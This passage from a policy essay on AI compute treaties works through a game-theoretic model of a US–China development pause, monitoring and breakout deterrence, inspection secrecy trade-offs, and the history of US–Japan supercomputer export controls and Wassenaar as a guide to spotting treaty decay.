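One remedy Fearon mentions is to transfer the sources of strength themselves. A rising state may want to give away part of its new power to remove its rival's reason to attack. He sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. Chips suit this remedy better than most sources of power, since governments can count them, ship them or place them in a facility that both sides control. Governments cannot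 hand over know-how in the same way, because the giver keeps it.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's numerical model describes a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. Both stop work that would make their AI models more capable but continue their safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Either can attempt a breakout, which in this model is a secret advance beyond the agreed limits.

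| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 for each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

Gan assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to full strategic control, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

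- if both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5;
- a country whose breakout goes unanswered gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2;
- if both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0;
- a country that keeps waiting while the other advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5.

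Monitoring changes this if inspectors find a breakout within the response window, the time in which the other country can still answer it effectively. Let w be that window in months and m the average number of findings per month while a breakout is under way. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). After a finding, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

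3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27m. Cooperation gains each country 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The lowest m that deters cheating reaches this limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from cooperation.

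The threat to restart must also be credible. In this example it is, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting.

Deterrence in this sense is weaker than most officials would assume. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors find only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. The other 68 per cent succeed, but the agreement still counts as stable in the model because a breakout isn't worth the risk on average. Even at the highest level of monitoring that both countries will pay for, about half of all breakouts would succeed in a 12-month window. Getting that share below 10 per cent would require a monitoring level (m) of 0.19, more than three times what the countries will pay for. A government that wants to be fairly sure of catching a violation would therefore reject an agreement that passes Gan's test.

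### Why the window shrinks while everyone complies

Gan bases the response window against the follower on the follower's catch-up time, which is how long it would need after breaking out to match the capability of a leader that stands still. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up.

Catching up takes so long because the follower has less left to learn from the leader's work as the gap narrows. This learning, called diffusion, closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but the last stretch depends on the follower's own research.

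The follower can do research faster as it gets more chips. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that four times the compute doubles the pace of research. After 24 months of compliance, the follower has sixteen times as much compute and can do research four times as fast. Its models have not improved, so a comparison of capabilities would show the same gap as when the agreement was signed. But if the follower broke out at that point, it would catch up with the leader in 5.74 months.

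| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Deterrence needs one finding every | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31.3 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 26.8 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22.5 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 18.5 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15.0 months | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each country gets less from cooperating than the 1.0 it would get from racing. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to last five years.

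A fixed deadline for detecting cheating fails for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year, which at the start is just soon enough to catch the follower before it overtakes the leader. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected it. A treaty with such a deadline should shorten it every year.

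The window shrinks because chips accumulate, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a country fill as many declared data centres as it likes. A limit on the total stock would hold catch-up time constant in Gan's model, but it would deprive both countries of computing for uses nobody wants to restrict. That is a large sacrifice unless the parties want a long pause.

Better algorithms would probably shorten the window too, but the model has no separate term for them. Suppose algorithms keep improving threefold a year despite the pause, and tripling their efficiency is worth as much as tripling the chips. Combined with the fourfold yearly growth in compute, that is a factor of 12 a year, or a doubling about every 3.3 months. When Gan tested a doubling time of three months, the last supportable month fell from 18.9 to 10.9.

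### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of it | 2.5 |
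| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The cost of monitoring has one of the largest effects, and drafters can influence it. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. By then, a breakout would not have time to succeed before the scheduled restart.

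The agreement also loses eight months if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding. The leader could keep its staff and machines ready to restart at once, but that readiness would help it to break out itself. Gan's example leaves out this effect because it fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months.

A follower with more compute of its own relies less on diffusion and catches up faster. In the extreme case in the table, it is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and it catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement is then impossible at the normal monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement requires a catch-up time of only 3.45 months, so the countries could at least begin one.

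When two countries have equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the window needs a different definition. Gan instead asks how large a lead a breakout must produce to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If it is nine months, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it is six, cooperation can't begin. An agreement between equals therefore depends on whether their governments think a short lead would be decisive.

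Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable without changing catch-up time. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, if the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Cutting the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs by the same proportion raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. The countries also have to verify the safety research, but the agreement still lasts longer than before unless verification adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

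How long cooperation lasts also depends on how the benefits are split. If the leader can expect 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the last month of cooperation falls to 10.8. At 45 per cent for the leader, it rises to 25.7. Fearon's idea of compensation can therefore be added to the model. Gan doesn't calculate a side payment, but by the same formulas, if the leader gave the follower something worth 0.2 for as long as both complied, the critical window would fall to about 5.4 months and cooperation would last until about month 26. A payment of 0.25 would be too much, because the leader would then be tempted to break out instead.

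### How far to trust the date

The figure of month 18.9 depends on assumed payoffs and an assumed monitoring cost, so it is not a forecast. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on any evidence. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which presented them as judgements in a worked example.

The date also depends on how dangerous a race is. The payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the simulation behind the model gives 80 per cent. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is supportable from then until month 10.4. In a milder version of the simulation,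 where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that it is supportable only until month 0.1.

Fear may therefore not be enough to hold an agreement together. Fear makes both countries value the pause more, but a government known to consider racing suicidal can't easily threaten to race. Such a government would need another response to a breakout, such as sanctions or sabotage, and the model includes none.

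Another assumption is that overtaking the leader at the level where both stopped is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause gets ahead. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower does research at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. If only the final milestone matters, this breakout gains the follower nothing. Month 18.9 therefore applies only where a temporary lead is itself useful, such as for a cyberattack.

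Gan also assumes that the leader's window stays at 12 months, although the leader's compute grows too. If that window also shrinks and a 12-month lead is decisive, the last month falls to 12.4.

Even when every condition holds, a race remains an equilibrium because neither country gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race. The conditions make cooperation possible, but the countries still have to convince each other that it will happen. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make an agreement harder to keep, and repeated renewals, which would probably make it easier.

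In every variant where the countries start with some time to respond, they have less of it after two years. This direction of change is more reliable than the date, and a drafter can use it without accepting any of the assumed payoffs.

### What estimates of the US–China gap imply

Gan distinguishes three quantities that people call "the gap": the distance between the two countries on some scale of capability, the lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now), and the catch-up time (how long the follower will take to catch up). Tests of existing models can measure the first two, but a pause depends on the third.

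The AI Futures Project puts the follower's lag at four to eight months and its catch-up time at roughly 12 months. Scher and colleagues estimated a catch-up time of six months for a Chinese company, which should be compared with the 12 months rather than with the lag. In Gan's example, an agreement requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months, so 12 months allows one that lasts until month 18.9 and six months allows none. At half the monitoring cost, a catch-up time of six months would be enough for an agreement to start, and it would last about 11 months if the follower does its own research.

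The two estimates can be reconciled if they assume different levels of Chinese dependence on American work. In a simplified version of the model with a catch-up time of 12 months, diffusion must supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, 80 per cent if it is six and 58 per cent if it is eight. Gan calculated these shares from the assumed catch-up time and lags and did not measure them. In the full calibration, the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would. That seems low for a country with its own AI chips and developers close to the frontier, and if the true figure is higher, the window is shorter.

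Gan also gives a formula for a follower that copies nothing. If it is L months behind and can do research at κ times the leader's pace, a breakout in month d of the pause catches up after

T = (12/ln 2) × ln[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12)/κ]

With the same relation between compute and research as before, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute has a κ of one half. At the start of the pause, the catch-up times in months are:

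| Lag | Equal compute | Half the leader's compute | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 months | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

Only three of these nine cases exceed 6.89 months. The most favourable case, with a lag of eight months and a quarter of the compute, supports cooperation until about month seven. Two governments could therefore agree on how far apart their best models are and still disagree about whether a pause is safe. Before they negotiate the length of a pause, they need estimates of the follower's compute and of how much the follower learns from the leader.

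The formula also applies to an outsider, who has no reason to wait or hide. A country 18 months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute would reach the frontier at which the leader paused in about 14 months if it kept developing AI from the day the pause began. That is less than the couple of years Scher and colleagues expected. On either estimate, a longer pause needs some way to restrain outsiders.

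### What inspectors would learn

Inspections also reveal secrets, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out and that may be the greater obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring must make a state's weapons programme transparent enough to show compliance but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. They argue that arms control is rare mainly because often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Only one state can arm in their original model, but the main results hold in an appendix extension where both can.

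In the 1963 test-ban talks, for example, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States asked for seven, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have reassured Washington, but they would also have created opportunities to spy. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

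The trade-off is harder for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. It compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A large AI data centre falls between the two. It is as conspicuous as a silo, but a single cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research and an intelligence agency.

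The *War on the Rocks* article considers a treaty under which the United States and China must declare training runs above a set size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. These would also show how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. AI adds to this risk because the tools that help inspectors spot a forbidden run also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data using AI systems built several years later.

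We can add these losses to Gan's example by raising the cost of monitoring. If a government values the secrets it gives away at a quarter of what it spends on monitoring, the agreement lasts until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If it values them at three-quarters, the agreement can't begin. As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring and give away more secrets. Some of those secrets, such as the location of a bottleneck, could shift the balance of power and so bring back the commitment problem.

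The trade-off affects the leader more because it has more valuable methods to protect and, if its officials believe that a large enough lead would be permanent, little reason to give a rival early warning. Such a treaty is therefore plausible only while neither side is sure that its lead would last, according to War on the Rocks. Vaynman's later book argues that domestic uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

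Engineers may be able to ease the trade-off by designing systems that report compliance and nothing else. The *War on the Rocks* article calls this "filterability" and adds that the inspected country must be able to check what leaves the building. It says the idea is still a conjecture when the adversary is a state.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the reporting into the chips. A small processor on each AI chip would produce verifiable reports on what the chip has done. Neither bloc would trust a processor made by the other, so each could supply its own, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. The paper gives an increase in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent as an example of what would be tolerable. The two blocs would still need a tamper-proof enclosure that both trust, and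 physical protection is harder to verify than software. The scheme would not cover chips that countries already own, so inspectors would have to monitor those by more intrusive means.

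## Recognise decay while the agreement is still in force

A government that no longer gains much from an agreement may stay in it for years, still sending delegates and filing reports but doing less and less of what it promised. The other parties need to notice this early, because a compute cap that no longer works still constrains the parties that obey it.

### Why agreements outlast their causes

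Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), explained why states keep institutions after the original reasons for them have disappeared. Institutions are hard to negotiate, and they give governments information about each other that would be hard to get otherwise. A government will therefore tolerate an agreement that suits it badly as long as the value of the information outweighs the effort of maintaining the agreement. Under a compute cap, the United States and China would learn a good deal from each other's declarations, so both might want to keep the inspectors long after the cap had stopped preventing anything dangerous.

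Of the 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades. Security organisations ended more often than most, and technical ones less often. Organisations with broad purposes were more likely to survive, as were those with worldwide membership. The security organisation proposed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have one narrow purpose, so it would start with two disadvantages. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, lists outside shocks among the main reasons organisations end. A jump in AI capability could well be such a shock.

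Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for a less visible kind of failure among international economic organisations since 1950. She counts an organisation as alive if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress on its mandate. A "zombie" keeps operating but achieves little, and a dead organisation no longer meets, even if it still exists in name. About 52 per cent of her sample were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead, so more than two in five of those still operating were achieving little. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, went dormant four months after its foundation in 1988 but kept convening meetings until 1994. Its members did not meet in full again until 2012.

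Gray explains the difference mainly by whether an organisation can attract good staff and let them make decisions. An agency that monitors compute would struggle to attract them, because it would need engineers whom AI companies pay far more than governments do. Her categories fit organisations with a permanent office. A treaty without one costs almost nothing to keep, so it can be even harder to notice when it becomes irrelevant.

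Wolfgang Streeck, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen have described several ways in which an institution can change while it formally continues. One is drift, which the first section introduced. Another is layering, in which people add new rules or exceptions to the old ones until the additions matter more. A third is conversion, in which they use the old rules for a new purpose. Gray gives ECOWAS as an example of conversion that worked well. West African governments founded it in 1975 to integrate their economies and made little progress, but from 1990 they turned it into an effective peacekeeping organisation. Conversion is a problem for members who still need the institution to serve its original purpose.

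### The control of supercomputers

The closest precedent for a compute limit is the control the United States and Japan placed on supercomputer exports. It governed sales, so legally it resembled a supply coalition more than a training cap. But it came to depend on a numerical limit on computing power, which the two governments had to keep revising as computers improved.

*Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US Commerce Department (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), describes the early history of the US-Japanese controls on supercomputer exports. By the early 1980s, Japanese companies were competing with American makers of the fastest machines, so Washington could no longer control the supply alone. In 1984 the two governments agreed to regulate exports jointly. For seven years they used a list of about ten named machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point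 operations per second. They never published the terms, and American manufacturers came to feel that the decisions were arbitrary and that Japanese firms were treated more leniently.

By late 1990, several European companies seemed ready to enter the market, and the accord did not bind them. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Each government got 30 days to review the other's licence applications. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which was not part of the main panel's findings, called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete.

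Makers of workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, soon found their products above the limit. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise it to 2,000, but Japan would agree only to 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) put the increase into American law. McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), dates the revisions of the accord to 1986, 1990 and 1994 but gives the same limits.

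From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, and countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing. The limit mattered most for the third tier, which included Russia, China and India.

| Date of the change | Limit in MTOPS (from 1996, for civilian buyers in the third tier) | Months since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – |
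| February 1994 | 1,500 | 32 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 23 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling on average about every 13 months. Officials left it unchanged for three and a half years, then changed it four times in eighteen months. The Bureau of Export Administration gave progress in the computer industry as the reason, both in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and in its rule for the last increase (2002). By 2004 a new desktop computer performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1991 limit.

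A rising limit can be a sign of good management or of surrender. When officials can no longer control the weaker machines, a higher limit lets them concentrate on the ones they still can. But every increase also opens up new uses to buyers through the machines it releases. Officials have to know what those uses are to tell whether they are managing well or surrendering.

### How the 1995 study tested the policy

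Goodman and colleagues reduced the policy to three premises:

- some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers;
- countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems;
- the computers have features that make it possible to control them.

If either of the first two is false, there is no reason for the control. If the third is false, the control can't work.

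The study used these premises to set a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control, for instance because manufacturers sell it in large numbers through many dealers. The upper bound is the performance required by the least demanding military uses that still need a more powerful computer than that. A limit makes sense only between the two. The lower bound rises as computers improve, and existing uses require less performance as software improves, so the range closes from both sides unless new and more demanding uses appear.

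In mid-1995 the lower bound was between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, but the limit in force was 1,500, so officials were spending effort on machines they had no real means of controlling. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of important military uses began at around 7,000 and another at around 10,000, so within about two years controls could no longer cover the first group.

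They found that the first premise still held, but less strongly than during the Cold War. They compared the limit with the needs of about 600 military research and testing applications, and a large number needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, on a 958-MTOPS machine. In 1991 the White House justified the accord mainly by citing the danger of nuclear weapons and missiles. Four years later, Goodman and colleagues concluded that nuclear design and code-breaking could no longer justify the control, because nearly all the basic work needed only computers that anyone could get. The control was still in place, but the case for it now rested mostly on military operations, such as processing radar images aboard an aircraft.

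They thought several countries met the second premise but did not test it, because they considered that a job for policymakers and intelligence agencies. A follow-up study in 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, re-examined the premises and concluded that neither the researchers nor the government had enough information to say which countries could use such computers productively for particular purposes. The government continued to rely on the second premise although nobody had properly checked it.

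The third premise held for the time being, since at least 250 installations worldwide were more powerful than the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues also wrote that it could fail if manufacturers stopped building specialised machines and instead sold ordinary components that buyers could combine into powerful systems.

The study had weaknesses, which its authors mostly acknowledged. They had about three months and paid little attention to networks of computers. They also assumed that a new model stays controllable for two years, though they admitted that one year might be more accurate for some. Because of these uncertainties, they wanted a review at least every twelve months. They observed that the government had previously put off reviews until pressure from industry became too strong to ignore.

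According to a university catalogue entry, *Building on the Basics* (1995) provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995 and for a renegotiated agreement with Japan. The new civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of the study's range of reasonable limits.

A drafter can apply the same test to a compute cap. The lower bound is the largest training run that someone could complete without inspectors noticing. Sixteen H100s, which the Scher draft leaves unmonitored, perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The upper bound is the compute required for the least demanding dangerous capability. If that is 10^24 FLOP at signature and falls threefold a year, the range between the bounds closes after seven and a half months. If it starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls at the same rate, the range closes after 4.8 years. The parties could repeat the calculation every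 year with measured values.

### Clusters and the change of metric

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, doubted that officials had needed to loosen the controls so much. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from 1998, reported that American manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in the third tier. It also suggested that buyers there could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. These findings are compatible with the argument of Goodman and colleagues, who called a machine uncontrollable if it was too common to track, which can be true even if every unit comes from an American company.

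The dispute soon mattered less. In May 1999, an advisory committee of the Commerce Department reported that people had linked readily available computers into clusters with up to about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit then in force. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled single machines, while a buyer could combine many permitted ones. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was therefore less useful than a single machine with the same rating, but still far better than what the limit was supposed to allow.

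The President had to justify each increase to Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the first report did not fully meet the legal requirements. According to GAO's 2000 review, the next two reports left out clusters, covered only some of the relevant military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect American security. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts. The department replied that it was already reviewing such questions, but it provided no documents when GAO asked for them. GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

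The next large increase came because, in early 2002, the Bush administration expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to flood the market. Such a server was rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, and that became the new limit. By then the limit mainly reflected which computers were about to become common. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the report found that the increases "were not adequately justified".

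The controls nevertheless continued. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them because no meaningful standard was left, but a 1997 law obliged him to keep them. That law had also added advance notices, a ten-day period for objections and checks on delivered machines. The result was layering, with more procedures around a limit that restrained less and less. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

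Critics had long complained that MTOPS did not account for how well machines worked together. Governments agreed on a replacement in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American rules the following April. The new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts additions and multiplications at 64-bit precision or higher, in weighted trillions of operations per second. Governments raised the new limit in December 2009 and again in 2011, 2013 and 2015, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

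Changing the metric can be necessary, but it makes it harder to see whether a limit has become looser. The new metric may also go out of date. AI developers do much of their training at 16 or 8 bits, which a 64-bit measure leaves out. An agreement that counts H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision could have the same problem if developers move to 4 bits. To keep the record comparable, the parties should calculate both the old and new metrics for a year or two after any change.

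### From CoCom to Wassenaar

For most of this period, the United States also controlled computers through a wider group of allies. They had set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept a common list, met regularly in Paris and could block each other's exports. Goodman and colleagues write that its control of powerful computers worked "beyond reasonable expectations" and that the Soviet bloc rarely succeeded in acquiring them secretly. McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the poor state of the bloc's technology after the collapse, which is weaker evidence because a planned economy had other reasons to fall behind.

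CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict exports to. Exports of the most powerful computers could still be controlled in 1995, so the political agreement behind CoCom failed before the technical assumption did. Someone who watched only the technology would have expected CoCom to last longer.

Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, followed in July 1996. It is voluntary and covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. The members agree on lists of goods to control, but each decides on its own licences, and the others cannot overrule it. When a member refuses a licence for the most sensitive goods, it tells the others within 60 days. Another member may still sell the same product to that buyer without breaking any rule, so a count of violations would not show that the arrangement was losing its effect.

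The lists still influenced members to some extent. An American rule in the Federal Register raised the licence-free level for computer technology and software to 190,000 MTOPS, but only for sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. Wassenaar's lists covered the same technology from 75,000 MTOPS. Officials held that any change for actual exports should wait until the partners agreed.

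Wassenaar's members change the lists by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can veto new restrictions, even though many other members have wanted to restrict exports to it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The members have still agreed on some changes, but several have also adopted controls outside the arrangement. For example, the United States, Britain, Japan and some European countries have introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. This keeps controls up to date in the countries that take part, but exporters can no longer rely on the common list to know what those countries control.

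This weakness is worse in the Scher draft, because either member of its two-country council can cause drift by doing nothing.

### Decay through weak enforcement at home

Governments have to turn an international decision into national law before companies need to obey it. The United States did this in less than five months for the metric agreed in December 2005, but later changes took longer. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) appeared about seven months after the 2011 decisions, and it also completed changes agreed in 2007, 2008 and 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) issued its rule about eight months after the 2013 decisions. The 2015 decisions took nine months (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). The last of the December 2021 decisions came into force in February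 and March 2023 (Federal Register, *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023).

Part of this delay had a domestic cause, so it is not clear evidence of steadily weakening commitment. The 1997 law required the President to report to Congress before a higher computer limit took effect, and in 2016 that report did not go out until June. The direction of a delayed change also matters, since exporters lose some business when a government is slow to relax a limit, while buyers have extra time to stock up when it is slow to tighten one.

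Enforcement also requires someone to check where the machines go. Until 1998, China did not let American officials inspect computers after delivery. The two governments then agreed on visits, but in January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue. Some were for computers that had become too slow to need control. In other cases, Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced machines with possible military uses. The figure of 700 combined inspections that no longer mattered, inspections delayed by a shortage of staff, and inspections that China had obstructed. A monitoring agency should report the three separately.

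The United States responded unevenly to violations. In 1997 American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer had reached a weapons research institute in Changsha, and it was back in the United States by November. Around the same time, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the nuclear weapons centre at Sarov, reportedly by evading the licence rules. Washington first demanded their return, but after two years of negotiation it accepted their transfer to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. The compromise removed the machines from the weapons laboratory, but it also showed other buyers that a violator might keep what it had obtained.

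Officials who enforce an agreement may have reasons to be lenient. American officials who licensed computer exports had to weigh security against the country's interest in selling abroad. Local officials can have even stronger motives. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only after the central government sent its own inspectors. A province or an American state that hopes for jobs and tax revenue from a data centre could be just as protective. The other parties might then see a violation that the national government neither ordered nor knew about.

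### Signs to watch for in a compute agreement

The table lists signs that inspectors, governments or outside researchers could observe. Few of them prove anything alone.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres arrive late or incomplete | A party is hiding capacity or has stopped caring | Too few staff, or many new sites at once. It is more worrying if the delays concern the largest or most secret sites |
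| Nobody revises the limits, lists or metric | Drift, especially if one party blocks every proposal | Little has changed. Repeated tests of the best permitted models can settle this |
| Limits rise whenever companies announce faster products | The parties are following the market | The weaker products are no longer controllable. Officials should be able to name the uses they are giving up |
| Exemptions grow | Layering that will empty the rule | Harmless uses, such as medical research, turned out to need more compute |
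| A party refuses inspections | Concealment, or a loss of trust in the inspectors | A real secret unrelated to the agreement. A party acting in good faith can offer another form of access |
| Breaches have no consequences | The others no longer consider enforcement worth its cost | Private pressure that has already worked. The offending activity should then have stopped |
| National laws lag further behind each decision | Falling priority | Domestic procedure, if other treaties suffer the same delays |
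| Members adopt controls in smaller groups | The common body can no longer decide | A trial run for a rule that the rest will adopt later |
| Officials defend the agreement with new reasons | The original purpose has gone | A newly discovered danger. The parties should then check whether the old limit suits it |
| A member withdraws | The start of a collapse | A dispute peculiar to that member |

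Repeated refusals of inspections and repeated failures to punish breaches are the clearest signs of decay, because both involve a decision by someone who knows the facts. A single refusal is much weaker evidence. Late declarations are among the most ambiguous signs, because an honest but overworked ministry and a dishonest one can have the same record for a year or more.

Withdrawal is an ambiguous sign of decay. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that some kinds of withdrawal speed up an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can lead the remaining members to reform it. Countries that left may also come back. This evidence comes from international organisations in general, and may not apply to an agreement that depends on two countries, because the departure of either would leave little to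 reform.

The parties can reduce the ambiguity by deciding what to count when they sign. For exemptions, the useful figure is the share of total compute they cover, because ten exemptions for hospitals matter less than one for a large military data centre. For inspections, it is the time between a request and entry, which will lengthen before a party openly refuses. For breaches, it is the time until the forbidden activity stops.

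They also need to decide who does the counting. The department that ran the supercomputer controls had little reason to declare them ineffective, and the most critical reviews came from an auditor that answered to Congress. A compute agreement could give a similar task to a small group of experts who have access to the declarations and publish their findings each year without needing the council's approval. Governments will dislike this because the group could embarrass them, so a drafter should write it into the agreement before there are unfavourable findings to publish.

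A long period without a reported violation is also ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone is complying or that the inspectors are looking in the wrong places. To find out, each party could hide a few small clusters, deposit a sealed record of their locations, and see how many the inspectors find. Gan's model of deterrence also requires a detection rate, which this test would let governments measure instead of guess.

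## Assess the chip and compute arrangements that exist now

The arrangements governments have made so far determine who can buy, host or share AI chips, but none limits the size of a training run. They are still the best available evidence on how compute agreements age, because several of their founding assumptions have already failed.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Founding assumption | State in December 2026 |
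|---|---|---|---|
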